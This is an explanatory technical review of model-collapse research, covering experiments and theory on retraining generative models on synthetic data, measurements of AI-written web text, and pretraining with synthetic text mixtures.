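Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained each generation from scratch. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, a name modelled on mad cow disease. Their main models were StyleGAN2, which generates photographic faces, and a diffusion model that generates handwritten digits. They measured Fréchet inception distance, precision and recall. Fréchet inception distance compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in real and generated pictures,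 and lower is better. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that resemble something the generator produces.

When each generation trained only on its predecessors' pictures, all three measures got worse. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger with every generation, and by the tenth the digits were illegible. The researchers also tried a common sampling setting that makes pictures more polished but less varied, much as a low temperature does for text. The digits then stayed legible, but the generator ended up drawing nearly the same ten digits every time, and recall fell to zero. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar outcome in another group's diffusion model. When that model trained on a mix of real and generated pictures, precision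 rose while recall fell sharply.

Alemohammad and colleagues then added real pictures to the training data. When each generation had enough fresh real pictures, quality and variety did not decline, and the end result did not depend on how good the first model was. When every generation used the same set of real pictures, the models still got worse, but more slowly.

Researchers disagree about whether an error that doubles and then levels off counts as collapse. The dispute is about training with this fixed set of real data, and it is based on a single curve, for StyleGAN2. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that fixed real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reprinted the curve in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and replied that it shows collapse avoided, not delayed. Both descriptions can fit the same curve, because the MAD definition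 requires only that the distance from the real data grow over the generations, and a distance can keep growing while approaching a ceiling.

A later paper from Alemohammad's group, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), makes a useful distinction between preventing the disorder completely and *mitigating* it, which means the error stays bounded but ends up above that of the first generation. By that standard the face generator's collapse was mitigated, because its error doubled but then stopped rising. "Inevitable degradation" and "avoids model collapse" therefore both overstate the result.

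### Replacement, accumulation and a fixed budget

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments compare the data policies more directly. They trained small models with GPT-2 and Llama 2 architectures on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. After each generation they sampled a new dataset of the same size, either discarded the old data or kept it, and trained a new model from scratch for one pass. By default, they sampled at a temperature of 1. The table shows their reported losses on held-out stories, converted to perplexities.

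| Model | 1st generation (original stories) | 4th, accumulation | 4th, replacement | 10th, replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 42M | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12.4 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 126M | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | not reported |

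When new synthetic data replaced the earlier training data, every model got much worse within four generations, and a low sampling temperature made the decline far more severe. No model got much worse when the synthetic data was added to the earlier data, even at the low temperature. The larger models started with lower perplexity, but replacing the data raised it by a similar proportion.

Accumulating data also makes the training set larger, so the researchers ran a control in which the latest model generated an entirely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. The 9M model reached a perplexity of 8.8 in the fourth generation, compared with 10.9 under ordinary replacement and 5.7 under accumulation. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the older data. In linear regression, the error of this control grows without bound, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, while under accumulation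 it grows like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which stays bounded. Between the fifth and tenth generations, the first sum rises by 28% and the second by 6%. Because both curves flatten, a few generations of noisy training runs can easily fail to show whether an error is bounded.

Accumulation probably lowered perplexity because the first models were undertrained. The generated stories contain no new information about the original ones, but one pass over a pool four times as large means four times as many training steps. In a test on a fifth of the stories, the 9M model reached a perplexity of 12.9 after one pass over the original data and 9.8 after one pass over the accumulated pool in the fourth generation. Three passes over the original data alone worked better for that model than adding generated stories, lowering its perplexity to 7.3.

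TinyStories is also a lenient test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the "real" data in this experiment is already synthetic, and it has a small vocabulary and few rare facts that a model could lose.

The same paper's other experiments gave less uniform results. For a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, replacement did nearly all its damage in the first synthetic generation, while accumulation kept the loss roughly constant over eight generations. Another experiment trained a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses pictures into a short code and rebuilds them, on photographs of celebrities' faces. Replacement reduced its output to a single face. Under accumulation its error still rose, though much more slowly, and glasses and accessories disappeared from the faces it generated. The network could still reproduce glasses accurately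 when given a photograph that contained them, so it had kept the ability to represent this rarer feature but had almost stopped using it. This matters because a model affects the next generation only through what it generates.

Accumulation can also fail if synthetic data is added too quickly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point to experiments by Gonzalo Martínez's group in which a different image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly despite accumulation. This seemed to happen only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the whole pool already held. At that rate, the share of real data falls to a third after one generation and a ninth after two, compared with a half and a third when every batch is the same size as the original dataset.

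Most developers cannot afford the compute to train on an ever-growing pool of data. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) therefore added a third policy, in which real and synthetic data accumulate but each generation trains on a random subset of fixed size. They compared the three policies on multivariate Gaussian estimation, kernel density estimation, and language model fine-tuning. Replacing the data each generation led to collapse in all three settings, while accumulating it and training on all of it kept test loss stable. With the fixed-size subset, test loss rose slowly.

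This middle result is plausible. Under full accumulation, the share of real data falls, but every real example stays in the training set. With equal batches and a fixed budget, a generation that draws from ten batches trains on a tenth as many real examples as the first generation did. A fact that appeared in twenty original documents would then appear in about two of those used for training, plus any text the models had written about it. Developers can choose which documents to keep, so a random subset is a pessimistic model of what they would do.

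All of these experiments use a single line of models, each trained on output from its predecessors. Text on the web comes from many models with different training data. One model's output may contain what another has lost, but models with similar training may also have the same gaps. Wu and colleagues' network theorem covers which models in such a group can collapse, but not how much variety the mixing would preserve in practice.

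### Rare categories and facts

The missing glasses are an example of a loss that barely changes the average error. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) designed an experiment to measure this kind of loss in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They trained an image generator on pictures of T-shirts and bags from Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small clothing pictures. Bags made up 20% of the real data. Each generation trained on 128 pictures, 72 of them fresh real ones and 56 generated by the previous model. In one condition, they also added random noise to the codes that the generator turned into pictures.

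After six rounds with noise, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, so counting bags would not have revealed a problem. But typical bags, defined as those the classifier scored at least as high as the median real bag, had fallen to 57% of their proper share, compared with 82% without noise. The noise made the classifier count some T-shirts as bags and turned typical bags into atypical ones. In an average round, it raised the share of returned pictures that counted as bags by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share that were typical bags by 3.7 points.

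Running hundreds of complete loops for every possible mix of data would take a lot of computation, so the researchers tried to forecast the losses from single generations. Once the previous model's output is known, probability theory gives the chance that a training set of 128 pictures contains any given number of typical bags. What a model does with such a set has to be measured, so they trained many separate models for one generation each. They then combined the two steps and repeated them over six rounds. They counted a run as a failure if typical bags ended below half their proper share.

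| Condition | Failures observed | Forecast | Forecast if models copied their data's proportions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Noise | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |

The last column corresponds roughly to the counting argument for the hoopoe, in which a model reproduces the frequencies of its training sample. That argument underestimates the risk in both conditions. The network loses typical bags for reasons beyond chance in sampling, so theorems that consider only sampling may underestimate the risk for real models.

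The method forecasts only what happens to categories that someone has already defined, so it can't discover which other rare categories will vanish. It also assumes that models respond to their data in much the same way in every round. In tests on simple two-dimensional data, the average forecast error was below six percentage points for nine of ten types of generator. It was above sixteen points for the tenth, a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler, whose stray outputs multiplied from round to round.

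In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a language model for hidden losses of factual knowledge. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on WikiText-2 passages of which 25%, 50% or 100% were synthetic. Each generation trained for only half an epoch so that the decline would be gradual. The researchers then asked the model 100 questions in each of five subjects, such as geography and world religions. The questions came from the exam benchmark MMLU and were rewritten to require short answers.

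Accuracy fell first, while the answers remained well formed and confidently worded, so a check on fluency alone would have missed the errors. Later, the model stopped following the format of the question and became incoherent. Accuracy began to fall within a few generations when all the training text was synthetic, and much later when 25% of it was.

The wording of the test also affected when the model appeared to fail. When half the training text was synthetic, prompts with worked examples stopped working on American history questions by the sixth generation, while short-answer prompts stayed above chance until about the eighth. The model's weights were the same for both kinds of prompt, so the generation in which a model is reported to collapse may depend partly on how the prompts are worded.

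It is less clear how much of the lost knowledge was due to synthetic text. Repeated fine-tuning on unrelated passages can erode knowledge even when people wrote every word, and the lowest synthetic share tested was 25%, so there was no run on real text alone for comparison. Still, the faster decline at higher shares suggests that the synthetic text contributed. In another test, Keisha and colleagues restricted the training passages to world religions and asked questions on that subject. Accuracy then fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation instead of 0.84. This could mean either that a narrow corpus resists collapse or that passages about religion keep refreshing the model's knowledge of the subject. The study covers one small model, and with 100 questions per subject, a single accuracy score has a standard error of up to five points.

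### Code models that review their own code

The experiments described so far trained models on unfiltered output, but developers normally filter synthetic data. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared several simple filters. In each of five rounds, a code model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these for 3,000 steps. Two filters applied fixed rules. One accepted programs that the Python compiler could parse, and the other rejected short or repetitive programs. Two others relied on the model itself. For these, the model wrote 20,000 programs. One filter kept the quarter that were most predictable to the model, and the other kept the quarter that the model rated most strongly as "good" rather than "bad".

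The next table shows how often a single attempt solved a problem from HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks with automatic tests. For each kind of filter, it gives the better of the two results.

| Model | Before | Round 5, no filter | Round 5, fixed rule | Round 5, self-review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
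| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting point, whatever the filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model, and they have a sound theoretical reason to distrust self-review. If the model writes program c for task x with probability p(c|x), and the filter accepts it with probability r(x,c), the next generation learns from

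$$q(c\mid x)=\frac{p(c\mid x)\,r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'}p(c'\mid x)\,r(x,c')}.$$

When the model approves equally of everything it is likely to write, r cancels out and q equals p, so the filter has no effect. The experiment showed signs of this, as the model's ratings of its own code rose over the rounds while its test scores fell. By round 5, 32% of the programs that passed Qwen2.5-Coder's self-review ran without errors, compared with 33% without a filter.

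The final scores do not show that outside checks worked better, though. Self-review had the best result on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On MBPP+, a second set of Python problems, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter, at 17.2% and 21.4%. Where the researchers repeated the comparison, they describe it as a robustness check with a single random seed, so gaps of two or three points between filters may be noise.

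The fixed rules were also very weak. The compiler check raised the share of working programs among those accepted from Qwen2.5-Coder from 33% to 90%, but "working" here means only that the program ran. A program can run and still return the wrong answer, and none of the filters in the main comparison tested answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training loops that check programs against a good test suite. None of the main runs fine-tuned on human code for the same number of steps, so part of the decline may also come from the fine-tuning recipe itself.

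Adding a little outside data did not stop the decline either. In one run, the researchers mixed 250 fresh, verified programs into each round's training set, about 5% of the total. After five rounds the model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% with the same filter but no fresh programs, and 36% with neither. These runs are too few to show that verified code does harm, but the result fits the coin example of retraining with one real flip per generation, in which a small amount of real data stops the model from freezing but doesn't keep it close to the truth.

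## Evidence from the web and from large-scale pretraining

Developers of large models collect text written by both people and chatbots from the web, then add synthetic text of their own. Retraining models of that size for ten generations would be far too expensive for an experiment, so the evidence about them is less direct. It comes from surveys of web pages, single pretraining runs with different amounts of synthetic text, and developers' accounts of their own data.

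### How much of the web comes from models

Researchers at the Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, estimate that 10% of English-language web pages showed signs of AI authorship in July 2026 (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026). They took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. The share was about 1% in snapshots from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the first half of 2026 it averaged 9.4% for .com pages, 4.6% for .org pages, and about 1% for .edu and .gov pages.

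Many of these pages are too old for a chatbot to have written them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, so this figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages from the July snapshot. Dated pages may also differ from the rest of the web.

Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, reports a much higher figure. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) analyzes 900,000 English pages, one per domain, that the company's crawler first found in April 2025. Ahrefs' detector found some AI text on 74.2% of them. It classed 71.7% of the pages as a mixture of human and AI writing, only 2.5% as entirely AI-written, and 25.8% as entirely human.

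Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports another estimate, which the marketing firm Graphite based on 65,000 web addresses. AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024, and the two have been roughly equal since. Graphite did not measure how many articles a chatbot drafted and a person then edited, but thinks these may be even more common.

The estimates differ mainly because they count different things:

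| Sample | A page counts if | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pages in the July 2026 snapshot | its AI score is at least 0.2 out of 1 | 10% |
| Dated pages in that snapshot, published since ChatGPT's release | its AI score is at least 0.2 out of 1 | 35% |
| Articles published since November 2024 | the detector classes the article as AI-generated | about 50% |
| Pages first found in April 2025 | any part of it looks AI-written | 74% |
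| Pages first found in April 2025 | all of it looks AI-written | 2.5% |

### What the detectors can tell

The detector in the Pew study is a language model with 3 billion parameters. Pangram, a company that makes detection software, trained it to score texts from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), using statistical differences in wording and sentence structure. The cut-off was only 0.2, so a page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished could count as showing signs of AI.

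Hardly anyone published chatbot text in 2021, so nearly all the pages flagged in the early snapshots must be false alarms. The false-alarm rate of about 1% is much lower than the 10% found in 2026. There is no similar way to estimate how much AI text the detector misses, because nobody knows who wrote the pages in a recent sample.

Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Two unrelated detectors that each flagged about 5% of pages would agree on 90% by chance, so the 96% is less impressive than it sounds. The published agreement figures imply that when one detector flagged a page, the other flagged it too only about 60% of the time. The detectors are therefore much better at tracking a trend across thousands of pages than at judging a single page.

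Law gives no error rate for the Ahrefs detector. False alarms matter more when one passage flagged as AI is enough to count the whole page as containing AI text. If a detector judged ten passages per page and wrongly flagged 5% of human passages, it would find AI text on 40% of pages written entirely by people.

Authorship is also only a rough guide to how a page would affect a model trained on it. A hiker who has a chatbot write up her notes on a washed-out bridge may publish a fact that no model had been trained on. Someone who rewords a chatbot's answer adds no new information, though a detector may well classify the page as human-written. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) similarly notes that text written by a person and a model together fits neither the human nor the synthetic category. The synthetic share of the web also differs from the share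 in a training set, because developers filter what they collect and still have their older crawls.

### Pretraining on mixtures of real and synthetic text

Pretraining experiments measure the effect of synthetic text directly, but usually for only one generation. In the largest of these studies, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote two kinds of synthetic text. For *rephrased* text, it rewrote real web pages as clean prose or as questions and answers, so the content still came from the pages. For *textbooks*, it wrote chapters from only keywords or an outline taken from the web.

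Each model's loss was measured on varied real English text. With large data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and in projections to larger models it was worse. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. A mixture with 33% textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with 67% did not.

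Kang and colleagues estimate that the best share of rephrased text is about 30%, but the finer search behind this figure tested 20% and 50% and nothing in between. Their web text was also unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a stronger baseline, a filtered web corpus called DCLM. They had a small model rewrite web pages in various formats, then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on twelve benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on DCLM alone gave a score of 13.8.

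| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Adding real text helped in every format, though hardly at all for maths problems. Every mixture tested, from 10% to 90% synthetic text, beat DCLM, and the best scores, around 16.8, came at 60% to 80%.

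The averages don't show that models trained partly on synthetic text did worse than the DCLM model on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. With the table format, for example, the HellaSwag score was 7.7, compared with 9.3 for the DCLM model. The same format raised the score on SQuAD, which asks for answers found in a passage, by almost 19 points.

The choice of test probably explains much of the gap between the two recommended shares, 30% and 60–80%. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text. Niklaus and colleagues mostly used benchmarks made up of questions, which synthetic text full of questions and worked answers resembles. They warn against confusing better data with data that merely matches a benchmark's format. Neither study measured rare facts separately.

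*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias, went further and used no ordinary web text. The developers expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning, and trained a 600-million-parameter model on roughly two passes over that text. They also trained two otherwise identical models, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents. Even after these two received extra training in answering questions, the synthetic-data model scored higher than both, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. It lagged other small models on tests of broad web knowledge, which is unsurprising given how few articles it started from.

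The same dataset ranked much lower in other tests. Niklaus and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter model on it and got an average score of 10.0, lower than with three of the four web corpora they tried. The two groups used different benchmarks and comparison data, so whether synthetic text beats web text depends heavily on which web text and which benchmarks.

*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that models performed worse as the share of synthetic text in their pretraining data rose. It also found that certain word sequences were heavily overrepresented in the synthetic text.

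Rephrasing has an advantage here because each document starts from a real page. The page supplies the facts and the rewriting model mainly has to keep them, which may also be why a stronger generator helps so little. In Kang and colleagues' tests, text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better for training than text from an 8-billion-parameter one. For most prompts, Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit from generators above 1 billion parameters.

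### Developers' own use of synthetic text

Some developers now use far more synthetic text than any of these experiments did. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model from the US company Arcee, whose data supplier, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web text, 1 trillion were in other languages, and 0.8 trillion were code. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens from a mixture of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mixture, about 40% of the mixture was synthetic.

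*It's All Training* lists MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA among other developers whose recent models rely on rephrasing. Microsoft had more mixed results with its Phi models. Phi-1.5 was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, but according to the same paper, later versions brought back selected web text. Kang and colleagues note that Microsoft's report on Phi-4 attributes better reasoning to synthetic data but acknowledges weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination.

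These reports show that a model can learn from trillions of synthetic tokens and still be useful. They are much weaker evidence that the synthetic text did no harm, because developers rarely publish a matching run without it, and if a data mixture did obvious damage, they would change the mixture before release.

### Whether realistic conditions prevent collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results on model collapse come from conditions that no leading developer would create. Replacing all earlier data with each new model's output amounts to deleting the rest of the internet after each model. Real training sets have instead grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Developers are getting better at filtering, and the models that write synthetic text are improving. The share of human text on the web is falling, but the leading companies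 already have copies of the web from before chatbots.

From this they conclude that error on real data will probably not rise catastrophically or grow without bound. They expect models to lose rare content and perhaps whole clusters of the data, though they cannot say how much or how quickly. They also think scaling laws may change. This forecast depends on their judgement of how realistic each study is. The accumulation results they rely on mostly concern average error, and they acknowledge that researchers had not yet worked out how a data policy affects the other forms of collapse.

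The mathematical case against this optimism is that even a small synthetic share can eventually stop a model from improving. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study linear regression in which a share p of the training labels comes from a slightly wrong rule. With n examples, d features and label noise of variance σ², the test error is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2,$$

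where c² measures how far the wrong rule is from the right one. The fitted rule ends up a fraction p of the way towards the wrong one, which is why the second term contains p². More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

For example, with 100 features and σ and c both equal to 1, the second term is 0.0001 when 1% of the data is synthetic. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01, so the synthetic data adds only 1% to the error. With a million examples it doubles the error, and with ten million the error is eleven times what it would be with real data alone. If 10% of the data is synthetic, the error already doubles at 10,000 examples.

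The formula assumes that real data follows exactly the right rule and that synthetic data always follows a wrong one, so synthetic data is bound to do harm. Web text is an imperfect guide to what developers want from a model, so rewriting it can help. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated their results to unlimited data and model size, nearly every mixture containing synthetic text had a lower final loss than web text alone. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation, but it goes against the claim that any share of synthetic data must do harm.

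Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models on simple children's stories, although another language model had written even the "real" stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. They expected a plateau to follow but did not observe one.

Their argument is stronger for rare topics, because synthetic text can be a small share of the whole dataset but a large share of the text on one topic. Suppose chatbots wrote 5% of all pages but six of the eight pages about a minor poet, and all six give the same wrong birth year. Adding more web pages of the same kind will not correct that error, and it will barely affect the average loss.

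Old copies of the web also go out of date. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* finds in its theoretical analysis that models can keep improving on a web full of synthetic text, as long as enough good original text keeps arriving. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, questions whether people will keep supplying that text once they can ask a model instead of finding things out themselves.

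In Le's simplest model, finding out a fact costs c, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. People who find out for themselves gain 1 − c. People who ask the model pay almost nothing and gain its accuracy, a. They switch to whichever pays more until the two are equal, so that

$$a = 1-c.$$

With c = 0.3, the model's accuracy settles at 70%. If 5% of facts change between model releases and copying is otherwise perfect, about 12% of the training text must come from people who found out the facts for themselves to keep accuracy at that level.

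This equilibrium depends on how users behave, and nobody has tested it on real ones. If users can check an answer at a cost of 0.05 and correct it when it is wrong, accuracy settles at 93% instead. Le did run a small retraining experiment with invented people and cities, in which the models gave more outdated answers the faster the facts changed. Keeping old text cannot prevent this kind of error, and average loss on an old test set would not reveal it.

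### Sameness in the outputs of deployed models

Schaeffer and colleagues regard loss of diversity as an existing problem, and it is easy to find within a single model. Niklaus and colleagues asked small, publicly available models to turn web pages into maths problems, and 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3 began with the same word, "Problem:". SmolLM2, a model of the same size, produced 1,897 different openings. It followed the instructions less reliably, giving complete solutions in 68% of a smaller sample compared with 100% for Qwen 3, but its text was better for training other models. The Pleias developers had a similar problem when they asked one large model for varied questions. Rotating the instructions still gave a narrow range of phrasings, so they fine-tuned a separate model to write questions and randomly varied what it had to write.

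Evidence that different model families write alike is less direct. Bestvater and colleagues found several habits spreading together on web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Text on the web comes from many models, and habits that differed between them would partly cancel out, so these increases are some evidence that the models share the same habits. However, a single popular chatbot could account for much of the change, and people may also be picking up the style.

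None of these measurements shows that training on synthetic data caused the sameness. Preference training can narrow a model's outputs even if people wrote all of its pretraining text. With the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a model uses two openings equally often and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher, that opening ends up in about 98% of answers when β = 0.05. Two companies whose raters like the same style could therefore end up with similar models, even if neither trained on the other's output.

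Models may also resemble one another because they learned from the same web pages or fine-tuning examples. Niklaus and colleagues suspect that SmolLM2's advantage comes partly from its fine-tuning data, which included rewriting tasks. To isolate the effect of synthetic web text, a developer would have to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on text from before ChatGPT and one on recent text, and compare their outputs before any preference training. Even then, the recent text would differ from the older text in its topics as well as in how much of it was synthetic.

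## Mathematical results on training loops that select by a reward

A model that retrains on faithful samples of its own output has no reason to move in any particular direction. If p_θ(y) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to an output y, the average training update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

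Sampling noise still changes the model, which is how it loses its tails, but the changes have no systematic direction. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested this in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and was trained on its own answers. In the standard version, they trained on each answer twice and cut off the least likely tokens when sampling. The entropy of the answers fell by 60% over four rounds, while accuracy on a separate test barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7% over five rounds. With exact sampling and only one training pass over the answers, entropy stayed flat in the one run they tried.

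Selection steers training toward the chosen outputs. Picking one of four candidates conveys up to two bits of information, and accepting or rejecting a single candidate conveys up to one. The model can learn about the world from these bits if they depend on facts about it, but bits that a program computes from the model's own probabilities add no information about the world.

### Retraining on the outputs people pick

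Many image services offer several pictures for each request, and users keep the one they like. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when developers retrain on the kept pictures. In their model, a person sees K samples and picks sample x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where the reward r measures how much people like it. When K is large, one round of retraining gives

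$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}.$$

This is the formula for ideal reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of β = 1/t, where t is the number of retraining rounds. Ten rounds of retraining on favourites therefore have the same effect as one reinforcement learning run with β = 0.1, although nobody computes a reward or trains on the rejected pictures.

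For any K of at least 2, the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where r_* is the highest reward within the first model's reach. The average can never exceed e^(r_*), so the variance has to shrink to zero. Ferbach and colleagues also identify the limit. The model ends up producing only outputs with the maximum reward, in the same relative proportions as the first model produced them.

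Suppose that 10% of a model's pictures show sunsets and that people score sunsets one point higher than everything else. With many candidates per pick, the share of sunsets rises to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94% over five rounds. With two candidates per pick, the share reaches only 47% after five rounds. In both cases, everything except sunsets eventually disappears. A weaker preference takes much longer. If the gap were 0.01 points, the odds of a sunset would take about 230 rounds to rise tenfold, even with many candidates.

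If the theorem's assumptions of unlimited samples and a perfect fit hold, the sunsets themselves stay as varied as before. With finite samples, rare kinds of sunset can vanish by chance, as the hoopoe did. Even in the limit, selection makes the best existing outputs common but cannot add any output that had zero probability under the first model.

The training loop maximises whatever the pickers respond to, including preferences that nobody intended. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues favoured pictures that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever the label. The classes became steadily more unequal in size because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

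Real data limits the drift. If a share s of each generation's data consists of picked samples and the rest is real, and s is below 1/K, then their bound can be written as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) \le \log\frac{1-s}{1-sK}$$

in every generation. With four candidates per pick and 10% synthetic data, the divergence stays below 0.41. The condition is strict, since four candidates allow at most a quarter of the data to be synthetic, but it is not necessary for stability. In the sunset example with pairs of candidates and half real data, the condition just fails, yet the share of sunsets settles at about 16%.

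These results assume that the people picking samples do so sincerely and have fixed tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an image model trained partly on samples chosen by adversaries. A limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's tastes change in response to what models show them, so the loop no longer has a fixed target.

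### How accurate a verifier must be

On tasks with right answers, a verifier can select for correctness instead of taste. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculate how good it has to be. In their setting, a model labels examples as one of two classes and gets a fraction ε wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept examples reaches perfect accuracy if

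$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and zero accuracy if ε is above this threshold. (Accuracy here means agreement with the best possible classifier.) The condition is equivalent to (1 − ε)φ > εψ, which means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the examples that pass.

An imperfect verifier can be good enough, but a small decline in its quality can make training fail. Suppose that 70% of the labels are wrong. If the verifier accepts 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones, the threshold is 75% and training succeeds. If it accepts 45% of the wrong labels instead, the threshold falls to 67% and the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth.

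The all-or-nothing result comes from the idealised setting. Without a verifier the threshold is 50%, so the theorem predicts perfect accuracy even when 49% of the labels are wrong. Real errors don't average out as reliably. Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Retraining on verified output began to beat the original model when the threshold was about 65%, which a verifier can reach while accepting every correct answer and 54% of the wrong ones. The original model was wrong about 80% of the time at the same tolerance, so the theorem would have required a threshold above about 80% and was only a rough guide.

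When answers are numbers, a verifier can also be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study linear regression with a verifier that accepts an answer if it lies within δ of the true value. A one-dimensional version shows how this corrects a model. Suppose the model's answers scatter around the truth with a small bias b and a standard deviation of σ. If δ is small compared with σ, the accepted answers have an average error of about

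$$b\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{3\sigma^2}.$$

With b = 0.3, σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the verifier accepts about 37% of the answers and reduces the bias to 0.025. Repeating the process shrinks the original bias by a similar factor each time. Sheen and Zhou prove a geometric decline of this kind for full regression.

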